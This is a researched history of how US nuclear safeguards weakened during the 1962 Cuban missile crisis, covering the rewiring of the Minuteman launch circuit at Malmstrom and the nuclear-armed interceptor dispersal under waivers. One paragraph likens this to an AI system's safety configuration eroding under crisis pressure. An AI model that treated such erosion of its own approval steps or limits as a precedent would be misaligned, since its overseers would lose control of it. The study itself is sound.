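# Loosening of nuclear safeguards during Cold War alerts and crises

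## Nuclear safeguards and what an alert does to them

Nuclear safeguards are the devices, rules and arrangements that prevent accidental or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. During the Cold War, the armed forces that held these weapons also had to be able to fire them at short notice. In a crisis, they raised their readiness by taking weapons out of storage, loading them on aircraft and sending the aircraft elsewhere. This weakened some safeguards but not others. According to disputed accounts, some had never been in effect.

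All of them serve two requirements, that a US weapon must always detonate on its target when the President orders it and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official handbook. Negative control, the "never" part, is the assurance that nobody uses a nuclear weapon without a valid order. Positive control, the "always" part, is the assurance that a valid order always leads to use. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), a study of a US Strategic Command instruction, uses "positive control" in this sense, but the handbook uses it to mean keeping a weapon secure in its custodian's hands, which is closer to negative control.

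Safeguards against unauthorised launch can also prevent retaliation. If a weapon needs a code from headquarters before it will arm, a rogue crew cannot use it, but neither can a loyal crew if an attack has destroyed the headquarters or cut the radio link. The political scientist Vipin Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), describes this as a choice between a force that fails safe and one that fails deadly when it loses contact with the centre. He argues that no state makes this choice permanently. Every state gives its forces the ability to fire at some point, but states differ in when they do so.

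In Narang's reading, Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime but would shift sharply towards positive control early in a crisis, because it could not count on its communications surviving an Indian attack. During the Cold War, the United States had already moved much of the way towards positive control in peacetime. Its missile submarines could fire without contact with Washington, and bomber crews on airborne alert were physically able to deliver their bombs. This matters for the American cases, because alerts there began with some safeguards already loose. Narang concedes that much of this is inference about other countries, since states hide these systems and rarely leave their peacetime postures.

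### Kinds of safeguard

A physical interlock blocks a weapon's firing circuit until certain conditions hold. One common type contains accelerometers and keeps the circuit dead until they sense the motion of the weapon's flight, which a warhead in a bunker never undergoes. Modern US weapons also have stronglinks, switches that respond only to one pattern of electrical pulses, and weaklinks, parts that disable the weapon by failing before the stronglinks do in a fire or crash. The Department of Defense requires that, before the enabling signals arrive, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a million per credible accident. Because this limit applies to each accident separately, anything that causes more accidents raises the total risk, even if nobody has altered the weapon.

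Coded locks, the best known of which is the permissive action link (PAL), keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States fitted them to its short-range weapons in Europe in the 1960s.

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. On the Titan II missile, for example, two keys had to turn at the same moment in switches too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*, citing Eric Schlosser). The rule protects well against a lone actor but less well against two people who collude or act under threat. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen 2017), a history of the practice written at Sandia National Laboratories, opens with the 1983 robbery of a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow. An insider told the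 robbers which two guards each knew part of the vault combination, and the robbers forced both to cooperate.

Separate storage keeps the parts of a weapon, or the weapon and its carrier, in different places. South Africa kept its six bombs disassembled, and according to Narang, political, military and scientific representatives all had to take part in assembling one. Early American bombs had a similar protection, because crews inserted the capsule of nuclear material separately. The sealed-pit weapons that replaced them had the material permanently inside. In October 1961 the Sandia Corporation, which ran Sandia Laboratory, reported on the safety of these weapons, many of which were already on high alert. The report listed risks ranging from equipment failure and human accident to deliberate unauthorised use, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, a research group that gets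 government papers declassified.

Limits on flying with live weapons keep a crash or a pilot's mistake from involving a nuclear warhead. In the late 1950s, US interceptors armed with the MB-1, a nuclear rocket for use against bombers, could cross into Canada only during a declared air defence warning and only as far north as the 54th parallel. Ground crews also park loaded aircraft far enough apart that a fire or explosion on one does not reach the next. This is easy on a large home base but hard on a borrowed airfield with a single parking apron.

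An alert affects some of these safeguards much more than others. It has no effect on an accelerometer. Separate storage has to end when readiness really increases, because raising readiness largely means putting the parts together. Flight limits and spacing are mostly written rules, so an order can relax them immediately. The two-person rule requires enough trained people in the right places, and dispersal, which scatters aircraft across many airfields so that one attack cannot destroy them all, leaves fewer of those people at each airfield.

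Some rules make no exception for alerts. A later U.S. Air Force standard requires measures against deliberately arming or launching a nuclear weapon "except upon execution of emergency war orders" or at the direction of competent authority. A raised alert is not a war order, so on paper the requirement still applies at every level of readiness short of war, although a competent authority could direct an exception.

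An alert can also raise the danger without loosening a safeguard, that is, without leaving it weaker than its peacetime standard. In October 1962 the number of B-52 bombers taking off each day on airborne alert rose from twelve to sixty-six. Even if every crew followed the peacetime rules exactly, there were more than five times as many chances for a loaded bomber to crash.

### The DEFCON scale and October 1962

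Until 1959 each American command had its own names for its stages of readiness, which officers recognised could cause serious confusion in an emergency. In August 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, approved a common scale of defence readiness conditions, or DEFCONs, which took effect on 1 November. The table follows the historical summary for July to December 1959 by NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, which initially kept its own terms and matched them to the new ones. The last column adds the readiness levels of American forces during the Cuban missile crisis.

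| Level | Name used in exercises | NORAD's equivalent in 1959 | October–November 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal readiness | Peacetime level for most forces |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Normal readiness with a closer intelligence watch | Peacetime level for Strategic Air Command |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Increased readiness, lower stages | Most forces, from 22 October |
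| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | Increased readiness, upper stages | Strategic Air Command only, from 24 October |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness | Not reached |

A change of alert level sets off what Smithsonian Magazine calls "a stack of scripted plans", but it does not authorise anyone to use a weapon. The effect on a given safeguard depends on what those plans contain. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, spent much of the Cold War at DEFCON 4, one step above the normal level for other forces.

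Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a count of the nuclear forces on both sides, supplies most of the dates for 1962:

- 14 October: a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographs Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy sees the evidence on the morning of the 16th.
- 22 October: SAC begins its enlarged airborne alert at 5 p.m. Washington time. At 7 p.m., as Kennedy goes on television to announce a naval quarantine of Cuba, US forces go to DEFCON 3. SAC's B-47 bombers start to disperse, and all 183 reach other airfields within a day.
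- 24 October: the quarantine takes effect, and at 10 a.m. SAC goes to DEFCON 2.
- 28 October: the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agrees to withdraw the missiles.
- 4 November: SAC reaches its peak, with more than 2,900 weapons ready for use, against 1,422 on 19 October.
- 21 November: SAC comes down from DEFCON 2. It is back at DEFCON 4 on the 27th.

DEFCON 2, the highest alert of the crisis, lasted four weeks, more than three of them after the settlement where accounts usually end. Any safeguard that SAC had relaxed for the duration of the alert stayed relaxed for all four weeks.

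It is fairly clear which senior officials ordered these measures. Notes in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) suggest that on 21 October the Pentagon was still discussing whether to impose DEFCON 2 or 3. The next day General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force Chief of Staff, sent a one-page memorandum, *Additional Decisions* (1962), to General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In it LeMay proposed starting the airborne alert, moving SAC towards "maximum readiness", dispersing both bombers and fighter-interceptors, and setting DEFCON 3 worldwide. Taylor wrote "OK" beside every item except maximum readiness, which he held back until the blockade began.

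On 23 October the Joint Chiefs cabled SAC to start bringing its forces to readiness at 1400 hours the next day (10 a.m. in Washington if the cable used Greenwich time, as military messages commonly did). SAC translated the instruction into DEFCON 2, the only one of the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, therefore had his superiors' authority for the alert. But an hour later, on his own initiative, he addressed his forces over an uncoded channel so that the Soviet Union would hear.

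LeMay's five proposals concern how many aircraft should be in the air, how many should be at other fields, and how soon everything should be ready. None mentions a safety rule. LeMay expected the bomber dispersal to attract little notice because SAC practised it regularly, which suggests that much of the detail already existed in plans. Taylor could approve all five proposals without deciding, or perhaps even knowing, how they would affect the spacing of aircraft on a particular apron or the rules at a particular missile site. Approval of an alert is therefore weak evidence that anyone senior approved each loosening of safeguards that came with it.

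### Four routes to a weaker safeguard

Safeguards can fall below their peacetime standard in four ways, which differ in who decides and what happens when the crisis ends.

One way an alert loosens safeguards is through relaxations written into the alert plan beforehand. The NORAD summary gives an example from Alaska. NORAD thought the Joint Chiefs' policy on flying interceptors with the MB-1 rocket was too restrictive for a place so near the Soviet Union, with so little warning time and so few airfields. It asked for a change in March 1959, and in December the Joint Chiefs agreed that three types of interceptor could fly in Alaska with the rocket under conditions of increased readiness, which on the new scale meant DEFCON 3 and 2. From then on, raising the alert level was enough to ease the limit. The border rule also changed that year, when a new agreement with Canada dropped the geographical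 limit and let the armed aircraft cross whenever NORAD's commander declared a sufficiently high state of readiness. Planning relaxations in advance gives officials time to consider them, as they did for nine months with Alaska, and a return to normal readiness should restore the old limit without anyone having to remember it. The drawback is that the limit can be eased during an alert without anyone reconsidering whether it is safe.

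Under a waiver, the rule stays in force, but someone with authority over it permits an exception, usually for a limited time. A squadron that lands at a crowded airfield might ask headquarters to let it park loaded aircraft closer together than the regulations allow. Someone then has to name the rule and decide whether to waive it, and the request should leave a message in the files. But the officer who answers has only minutes or hours to decide, while the planners had months, and a refusal may leave the aircraft unready.

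Local improvisation happens when people on the spot change equipment or procedures before anyone with authority over the rule has approved. Crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana reportedly did this in October 1962 while hurrying to put the first Minuteman missiles on alert. Nobody has weighed the risk of such a change in advance or set a date for undoing it. Improvisations are also the hardest changes to find afterwards because the people who made them had little reason to write them down, so a thin record is poor evidence that they were rare.

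In the remaining case, a safeguard is installed but was never made effective, even before a crisis. A lock, for example, protects nothing if everyone knows its code. Whether Minuteman missiles had such a lock has long been disputed. An alert does not loosen a safeguard that was already ineffective, but the failure still matters because leaders who raise the alert may be counting on that safeguard.

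A case can fit more than one of these categories. A plan may let a commander grant waivers, and headquarters may approve an improvisation after the fact. The most workable test is whether someone approved the change before people put it into use. If not, it was an improvisation, even if approval followed the next morning.

The adjustable limits on an AI system, called its safety configuration, could weaken in the same ways. These limits set how confident the system must be before it acts, which steps need a person's approval, what it has permission to do and what it refuses. The nuclear record is evidence about whether settings chosen in peacetime would stay in place during a crisis that requires fast action.

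## Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base, October 1962

The Minuteman was a new solid-fuelled missile that its crews were supposed to launch within two minutes of an order. Each crew of two was in charge of ten missiles from an underground launch control centre. To guard against a mistaken or disloyal crew, the missile's designers required launch commands from two centres. When the Cuban missile crisis began, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the first Minuteman base, had only one centre ready. Within days, airmen there bypassed the two-centre rule by wiring part of a second centre's equipment into the first.

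### The two-centre rule

A complete Minuteman squadron had fifty missiles and five control centres, all joined by buried cables. Each silo was between 3.5 and 17.5 miles from its own control centre, according to *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (2021) by Hallsell, the official historian of the missile wing at Malmstrom.

A fuller description of the launch system comes from a committee that the Air Force set up in July 1961 under James Fletcher of the Space General Corporation. Its report, which survives in the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Fletcher Committee* file, describes a launch that went roughly like this:

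1. A crew with a valid order turned its keys, and its centre sent a coded launch command over the cables to every silo in the squadron.
2. The equipment in each silo checked the command, relayed it to other silos, and from then on ignored any further launch command from the same centre.
3. The missile now had one "vote" for launch. A command from a second centre supplied the other and started the countdown.
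4. Between the two votes, any centre could send an inhibit command, which put the missiles on hold. A second launch command overrode the hold, because otherwise an enemy agent could have blocked a real launch by sending inhibits.

An immediate launch required two centres, but if an attack destroyed all but one, the remaining centre could still launch the squadron after a six-hour delay. In a finished squadron, the delay would give the other centres time to notice a rogue command and inhibit it.

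In October 1962 Malmstrom had no other launch centres that could stop a launch. If the delay feature was working, a crew in the single centre could in principle have launched by waiting six hours, unless someone drove out to the silos and stopped it. But a launch delayed that long was of little use to SAC, since Soviet missiles would have needed only about half an hour to arrive. To count as ready, the new missiles had to be able to launch immediately, which required two votes.

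### What the Fletcher Committee had warned about

The committee was formed because Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had been pressing the Air Force about Minuteman since the spring of 1961, first on flexibility in targeting and then on safety as well. Its members came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harvard, the RAND Corporation, the CIA and elsewhere. They reported on 27 September 1961, thirteen months before the crisis.

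Their engineers rated Minuteman's protection against the accidental launch of a single missile "unsatisfactory", and against that of a whole squadron marginal. One worry was a mechanical decoder in the silo, which made the last check on a launch command. It advanced one step for each correct digit of an 18-digit binary code and reset at any wrong one. There were about 262,000 possible codes, and the decoder could try about ten sequences a second, so random electrical signals reaching it would probably have triggered a launch in about 15 hours. Those signals would first have had to get past other checks, and the engineers thought the launch message as a whole was long enough. Official estimates of the probability of an accidental launch were tiny, but the committee thought such small probabilities had "very little meaning" because it was much more likely that the designers had overlooked the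 worst fault.

Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer and a critic of the Air Force's safety claims, quotes a 1962 checklist with crew instructions for a fault of this kind. A certain alarm meant that the missile had already met about half the conditions for launch and that "a single error or additional malfunction" could start a countdown. The crew was to begin calibrating the missile at once, which would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes.

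The Fletcher Committee also doubted that two people were enough to control a launch, since fifty missiles might go at once. It wanted a simple wall between the two officers in each centre so that neither could coerce the other during the launch. It recommended a separate enabling switch for every missile, so that no launch command would work until someone had deliberately made the missile ready. The accounts of October 1962 do not establish whether the first missiles at Malmstrom had this switch. The history of the enable code later used with such a switch is disputed.

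A short item near the end of the committee's second volume is the most relevant to Malmstrom. In it, the committee warned that the period between activating the first missile and activating the first fifty would be "extremely dangerous because several squadron safety rules are not in effect". It asked for extra caution and a carefully organised activation plan, but admitted that it had not studied the problem in detail. Its engineers added that major weapons accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, when people had removed one or more safeguards.

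When the crisis came, Malmstrom's first squadron was only partly built. It had ten of its fifty missiles and one of its five launch control centres, and the contractor was still testing them. The Air Force had a written warning that the safeguards of a squadron at this stage might not work. It is unclear whether anyone at the base, or anyone at SAC who dealt with the alert, had read it.

### Wiring a second control unit into Alpha

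After Kennedy's television address on 22 October, General Power, SAC's commander, instructed Colonel Burton Andrus, commander of the 341st Strategic Missile Wing at Malmstrom, to determine whether the wing could put all ten missiles of its first group, Alpha Flight, on alert and to find a way to launch them (Hallsell, 2021). Hallsell uses the stronger word "ordered" in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (2022).

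SAC went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October. That day it agreed with Air Force Systems Command, which was still responsible for the unfinished missile sites, to take control of any that could fire in an emergency. University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (2016) gives the same date for the contractor's handover of Alpha Flight to the wing. Construction was finished and the equipment was in place, but Boeing had not completed its tests, and Hallsell notes that the maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead. One weapons specialist at the wing remembered working 16-hour days, including weekends. Burr notes in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* that contractors had to stay at the sites to keep the missiles on alert.

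Andrus later recalled, in a passage that Hallsell quotes, that his men solved the problem by putting "the critical part of a second launch control unit" into the circuitry of Alpha's control centre. A double crew of four could then launch the missiles by turning four keys at the same moment.

They needed the extra hardware because a silo ignored repeat commands from the same centre, so turning Alpha's keys twice would not have counted as two votes. The added part presumably made the silos register a second vote from Alpha as though it had come from another centre, so both votes could come from one room.

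In 1961 the Fletcher Committee had found the Ballistic Systems Division, the office developing Minuteman, very reluctant to make "quick and dirty" changes. Testing and reviewing a major change could take two years. Andrus's men changed the most sensitive part of the launch system in about five days, assuming they started when Power's instruction arrived.

According to Hallsell, the first missile, in silo A-06 near Neihart, went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October. Andrus reported to SAC that the new weapon had entered the war plan, and five days later all ten missiles were on alert.

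Other sources differ on the date. The University of Arkansas Press chronology also gives 27 October. Wright (2003), in *Malmstrom remembers Cuban missile crisis*, an earlier article from the wing's history office, says A-06 went on alert at 6:16 p.m., apparently on the 24th. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *50th Anniversary of ICBMs celebration brings large crowd* implies the 26th, and *Wing I*, a page on a website about the missile's history, gives 11:16 a.m. that day. *Minuteman I Test*, another page on that site, puts the whole flight on alert on the 22nd, which can hardly be right because the wing did not receive the missiles until the 24th.

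The 27th is the best supported of these dates. Some of the others may be the dates of earlier steps, such as the first crew taking its place at the console. The date determines how long anyone had to check the altered system. By Hallsell's dates, three days passed between the handover and the first alert, but only hours did if Wright means the 24th.

The military gain was small. Alpha Flight supplied ten of the 186 missiles that SAC had on alert by 3 November. At least half of the ten joined the alert after the settlement of 28 October, according to both Hallsell's dates and Wright's.

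### Locked lids and the crew that had to open them

SAC asked the Ballistic Systems Division to evaluate immediately whether Alpha Flight could launch by accident. Hallsell writes that the system passed. SAC still ordered crews to close the heavy steel lids over the silos, disconnect the explosive charges that would blow them open, lock the lids by hand and leave a safety switch in the safe position. With these precautions in place, a missile that fired by accident would have exploded under its lid.

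Before a missile could be launched on a real order, a maintenance crew would have had to reconnect the charges at the silo. The crew would then have had to jump into a waiting pickup truck and, in the words of the historian Michael Dobbs, "run like hell". Hallsell calls this crew a "suicide squad".

This was a strong protection against an accident. It did not depend on anyone having understood the electronics, the part of the system the Fletcher Committee had trusted least. The committee's report also describes a maintenance switch at each silo that cut power to the igniter and the lid. If this was the safety switch that SAC ordered set to safe, a stray signal would probably not have ignited the missile at all.

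The locked lids also restored some of the separation that the rewiring had removed, because a successful launch again needed people in two places several miles apart to cooperate. How much this helped against a disloyal launch crew depends on how the maintenance crew would have learned of a launch order, which Hallsell does not describe. They were an independent check if they heard it directly from higher command, but if they heard it from the four men in Alpha's control centre, those men could have lied to them.

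The lids would have slowed every launch, undoing part of what the rewiring had gained, so SAC was evidently willing to give up some speed for safety. A missile that ignited in a closed silo would also have burned or exploded around its own warhead. In 1961 the military group that reviewed Minuteman's nuclear safety had been most concerned about a silo fire, and the Fletcher Committee had asked for an analysis of what such a fire might do to the warhead. SAC was accepting some risk of an explosion in Montana to reduce the risk of a launch at the Soviet Union. That seems the right choice, since an accident in Montana would have been much less likely to start a war.

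Andrus was not entirely reassured. He later wrote that his men were nervous, and that being 99% sure that there would be no inadvertent launch was not good enough when one could start a world war.

### Why two crews in one room are not two crews apart

Four keys in one room may look as safe as two keys in each of two rooms, since four people have to act either way. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the chance that a given crew would launch without orders during the alert is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. If two crews decide independently, the chance that both do so is

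0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or one in a hundred million. Now put the second crew in the same room. It sees the first crew reach for its keys, hears them insist that the order is genuine, and has perhaps a minute to decide. If it follows the first crew half the time, the chance of an unauthorised launch is

0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005,

or one in twenty thousand. This is 5,000 times higher, although the number of people and keys is the same. Nearly all of the protection came from the second crew's independence, as the figures for other degrees of influence show.

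| Chance that the second crew follows the first | Chance of an unauthorised launch | Compared with independent crews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (no influence) | 1 in 100,000,000 | Same |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 times higher |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times higher |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 times higher |

The same calculation can include the locked lids. If the maintenance crew would refuse nine times out of ten to open a silo without hearing the order themselves, the last figure falls from one in 20,000 to one in 200,000. This is an improvement, but the chance is still 500 times higher than with two independent crews.

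The top row gives too optimistic a picture of the original design. Crews in separate centres belonged to the same wing, had the same training and would have been living through the same crisis. The Fletcher Committee objected in 1961 that safety calculations usually assume events are independent, which is not appropriate for people in similar surroundings. It had no systematic data, but pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers came in spurts. It also expected a crew that had just seen another centre's launch command arrive to be "quite trigger happy".

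If one separated crew would have followed the other one time in a hundred, moving them into one room made an unauthorised launch 50 times more likely, not 5,000. The true figure is unknown, but there is much less doubt that the move raised the risk, because a crew can't stare at, shout at or pull a gun on a crew in another centre.

### When the two-centre rule came back

Hallsell gives no date for the removal of the extra unit. The original procedure could not work until a second control centre was ready, and the wing's second group of missiles, which had its own centre, went on alert on 11 December. In *Malmstrom AFB Wing One Day*, a video for the base's yearly celebration of the first alert, Volkmar (2024) says Malmstrom has been on constant alert since October 1962.

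If Alpha Flight stayed on alert with the altered wiring until the second centre was ready, the arrangement lasted about 45 days. SAC left DEFCON 2 on 21 November, so the loosening would have continued for almost three weeks after the alert that prompted it. The two-centre rule would then have returned because the second centre was finished, regardless of the crisis.

### Sagan's claim of altered evidence

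Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made a more serious charge in a conference talk shortly before publishing his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to Connor's article in The Independent, *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, Sagan said that officers at Malmstrom had "jerry-rigged" their missiles so they could launch them immediately on their own. He also said that during an investigation after the crisis, "the evidence was altered" to keep higher authorities from finding out.

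Sagan and Hallsell agree on the central fact that airmen changed the equipment so that one centre could launch on its own. Sagan's word "immediately" also fits the design, since one centre could already launch alone after six hours and the change removed that wait.

Connor adds, correctly, that the change allowed officers to launch without authorisation from Washington. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that only the President could authorise a Minuteman launch, but the 1961 design relied on crews to obey this rule. The Fletcher Committee file considers whether a crew might send a launch command through error, confusion or disloyalty, and the safeguard it describes is the need for a second centre. Under that design, two disloyal crews in a finished squadron could also have launched without Washington. After the rewiring, conspirators needed to control only one room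 and then get the lids open.

The two accounts differ over who was responsible. In Hallsell's, Andrus was carrying out an instruction from the head of SAC. In Sagan's, as Connor reports it, the officers gave themselves the ability. *SAC during the 13 Days of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Ritter, 2012), an article from an Air Force history office, provides some support for Hallsell's account. Ritter writes that special orders came down to bypass certain safety regulations so that SAC's missiles would be usable, though the article does not name Malmstrom.

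Both could be partly right. An instruction to find a way to launch would have authorised the result without specifying the method, and Power may never have learned what Andrus did. The order of events between 24 and 27 October matters here, but Hallsell does not give it. If the Ballistic Systems Division evaluated Alpha Flight after the rewiring, then engineers outside the wing had examined the altered circuit and SAC had accepted it. If the evaluation came first, the crews went on to use a different system from the one that passed.

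The claim of altered evidence is harder to assess. Connor's article does not identify the investigators, the documents or the people who changed them. Hallsell mentions no investigation and does not cite Sagan. Hallsell's account of the rewiring relies mainly on Andrus, who had an obvious interest in presenting it as something his superiors wanted. But Andrus also boasted about it, writing that there was no weapon system professional airmen "could not outsmart". He does not sound like someone hiding what he had done, but his recollection is undated, which makes it poor evidence of what he or his officers told an investigator at the time.

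Power's instruction therefore seems well supported, while the evidence for the alleged cover-up is Sagan's word as Connor reports it. If the instruction covered the rewiring, someone senior had approved the change before the missiles went on alert, and it was less of a local improvisation than Sagan's description suggests. But Power was responsible for having missiles ready, and none of these accounts describes anyone above SAC, including McNamara, approving the change. McNamara's office had spent much of the previous year asking whether Minuteman was safe from an unwanted launch.

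## Nuclear-armed interceptors sent to other airfields, October 1962

On the afternoon of 22 October 1962, the US Air Force's Air Defense Command (ADC) set aside a written nuclear safety rule and sent about 160 fighter-interceptors to other airfields with nuclear weapons aboard. The interceptors' job was to shoot down Soviet bombers over North America. Four in five carried the MB-1 Genie, a rocket that the rules kept on the ground until DEFCON 1 or an air defence emergency. ADC went to DEFCON 3 that evening and no higher. Only Strategic Air Command reached DEFCON 2.

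### The Genie and the ban on flying it

The Genie was an unguided rocket about nine and a half feet long that weighed more than 800 pounds. According to Ray's *Nuclear Armament*, an official ADC history, the rocket could fly about six miles at roughly three times the speed of sound, and its explosion would have destroyed anything within a mile. The other weapon in the dispersal, the GAR-11, was a smaller guided missile with a nuclear warhead.

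A Genie could not arm itself until it had travelled a certain distance from the aircraft. If a fire or crash set off the warhead's conventional explosive, the blast would not compress the plutonium evenly enough for a nuclear explosion, but it could still contaminate the area.

The ban on flying dealt with the remaining dangers, such as a crash, a dropped rocket or a mistaken launch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff imposed it when the Genie entered service in January 1957. ADC argued that it could control the contamination from a crash and asked them to ease the ban, but they refused. President Eisenhower signed a fuller set of safety rules in late 1959. By 1962 Air Force regulations allowed flights with a Genie only at DEFCON 1 or in an air defence emergency, when both civilian and military defence plans took effect. Aircraft with the GAR-11 could fly at DEFCON 3 or any higher alert.

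The early mishaps that Ray lists suggest that the ban was worthwhile. Four times in 1957 and 1958, a practice Genie with a dummy warhead fell off an interceptor as it landed, because a bolt snapped under much less stress than it was designed to withstand. Without the ban, some of those rockets might have been live. Over the next year or so, the explosive bolts for jettisoning the rocket went off by accident at least five times. One of those accidents, at Ellsworth Air Force Base in May 1959, released a live Genie, but the loading trailer was still underneath and caught it. ADC replaced the faulty parts.

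### An order that contradicted the rules

ADC wanted to disperse its interceptors because 28 of its 41 squadrons shared bases with SAC units or air defence control centres, which Soviet missiles would probably hit first. Ray writes in *Interceptor Dispersal* that from February 1962 each squadron kept a third of its aircraft ready to leave within 15 minutes, most of them with nuclear weapons loaded. The dispersal airfields were not due to have nuclear weapons until the last phase of the programme, so the aircraft had to bring their own.

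The planners expected dispersal to follow a warning of missile attack. By then there would presumably have been an air defence emergency, so the ban would no longer have applied. In October 1962 there was no such warning. Continental Air Defense Command (CONAD), the American part of NORAD, directed ADC's aircraft in operations, and it ordered the dispersal by telephone shortly after 3 p.m. Washington time. ADC was still at DEFCON 5 and did not go to DEFCON 3 until 7 p.m.

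Two of ADC's regional divisions noticed the contradiction, according to *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis* (McMullen, Volan and colleagues), a collection of accounts by ADC's headquarters and divisional historians. In the Pacific Northwest, the 25th Air Division's director of operations thought CONAD had made a mistake and called back to check. CONAD repeated the order, and about five minutes after the first call the division told its units to go. The 28th Air Division in California also asked for clarification. Its first armed fighters took off at 12:59 p.m. local time, an hour after the order.

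The officers who asked did what a safety system needs people to do, and asking took very little time. But they could establish only that CONAD meant what it had said. Staff in the 28th's interceptor branch knew even less. They first learned of the dispersal when they heard F-101s taking off, and wondered whether radar had detected a missile attack.

Ray writes that CONAD's commander gave the order after the Joint Chiefs had authorised it. General Taylor had approved the dispersal of interceptors that day in LeMay's memorandum, which mentioned no safety rule. Ray's account of the exception does not mention President Kennedy, although his predecessor had signed the rules. Still, the Joint Chiefs' approval makes this loosening better authorised than the rewiring at Malmstrom, for which there is no evidence of approval above SAC.

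Aircraft from 28 squadrons flew to 16 airfields, the first time ADC's interceptors had deployed with nuclear weapons. McMullen and colleagues count 161 aircraft, which the table breaks down by type. The last column is based on the assumption that every aircraft carried its full nuclear load.

| Interceptor | Aircraft dispersed | Crew | Nuclear load | Total weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-101B | 66 | 2 | Two Genies | 132 |
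| F-106A | 64 | 1 | One Genie | 64 |
| F-102A | 31 | 1 | One GAR-11 | 31 |
| All | 161 | | | 227 |

Both of Ray's histories give 169 aircraft, without explaining the difference from the lower figure. The lower figure is easier to check because it comes with a breakdown, but Ray may have included a few aircraft that moved later. All three histories agree on the numbers of squadrons and airfields.

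The flights also weakened the two-person rule, which ADC had adopted in 1959. As the crew column shows, a single pilot had sole control of a nuclear weapon in 95 of the 161 aircraft. He was not supposed to fire it on his own judgement. In the north-eastern United States, for example, a form of pre-delegation gave the decision to use nuclear weapons against hostile aircraft to the regional commander, a major general. But nothing on board a single-seat fighter required a second person's consent.

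The first flights also left without safety pins in the weapons. The 28th Air Division's nuclear safety officer wrote in January 1963 that a pilot could have caused a full nuclear detonation "by an inadvertent act". The officer may have overstated the danger, since a single slip was probably not enough. Under the rules Ray describes, two cockpit switches were sealed in the safe position, and the rocket had to launch and fly some distance before it armed. Without the pins, though, there was one less barrier against a mistaken launch.

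The interceptors nearest Cuba needed no such exception because they all carried conventional weapons, as CONAD's commander had specified when he sent for reinforcements. ADC had 104 of them in Florida by 22 October. The rules for engaging Cuban or Soviet aircraft there also allowed only non-nuclear weapons, unless the aircraft were part of a coordinated Soviet attack.

### Safer flights that could not drop their weapons

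On 24 October CONAD let squadrons rotate aircraft between home and dispersal airfields, under stricter conditions than on the first day. An aircraft going home had to leave its nuclear weapons behind unless the weapons needed maintenance or inspection at the home airfield. Before a Genie was flown, ground crews had to insert a safety pin in its igniter and remove the cartridges that ejected it from its rack. The 25th Air Division, which was also flying extra weapons to Paine Field near Seattle, allowed such flights only in daylight and over water or thinly populated land where possible.

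Without the cartridges, a pilot in trouble could not jettison the weapon. Air Force rules allowed him to jettison it if landing with it seemed more dangerous. One squadron commander in the Northwest thought CONAD was wrong to remove this option. The commander also wanted cargo aircraft to carry the weapons. His division replied that it would have to take the weapons apart and then wait three to five days for a transport.

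The 28th Air Division stopped its ferry flights and took the matter to ADC. ADC answered that the Joint Chiefs had approved CONAD's instructions and that these took precedence during the crisis, so the division complied. The two sides worried about different accidents. CONAD's configuration made it much harder to release or launch a Genie by mistake, but made an engine failure or an onboard fire more dangerous. After the crisis, the division recommended following the Air Force rules strictly, while its CONAD counterpart wanted CONAD's commander to choose the configuration to suit the circumstances. They had not settled the question by the end of the year.

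Leaving weapons behind reduced the risk in the air but meant more handling on the ground. Each time a fresh aircraft replaced one at a dispersal airfield, crews had to unload the weapons from the first and load the second, often while crouching under a low fuselage. In the eastern United States, commanders could swap aircraft every 72 hours.

### Crowded ramps and borrowed guards

ADC had found in 1961 that it could not keep a third of its aircraft on alert without parking nuclear-armed ones closer together than the safety rules allowed, and the dispersal airfields had even less room. Ray records that ADC granted interim waivers of the spacing rules so that armed interceptors could stand alert there. On 26 October it also let local commanders in the East waive the rules on explosives for 72 hours during operational emergencies. The dispersal lasted almost four weeks, so a crowded airfield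 would have needed further permission.

SAC's dispersal made the crowding worse. Its bombers arrived unannounced at four of ADC's dispersal airfields and six of ADC's home bases. Four B-47s arrived at Oxnard, California, on 24 October, and the fighter group there requested and received a spacing waiver to accommodate them.

ADC's broadest waiver concerned flying limits. It authorised division commanders to lift operational and safety restrictions on all three types of interceptor at DEFCON 3 or above. The staff of the 25th Air Division then discovered that they had no list of the restrictions, which had accumulated in handbooks and directives over the years. Well after the crisis ended, they were still working out which ones to lift.

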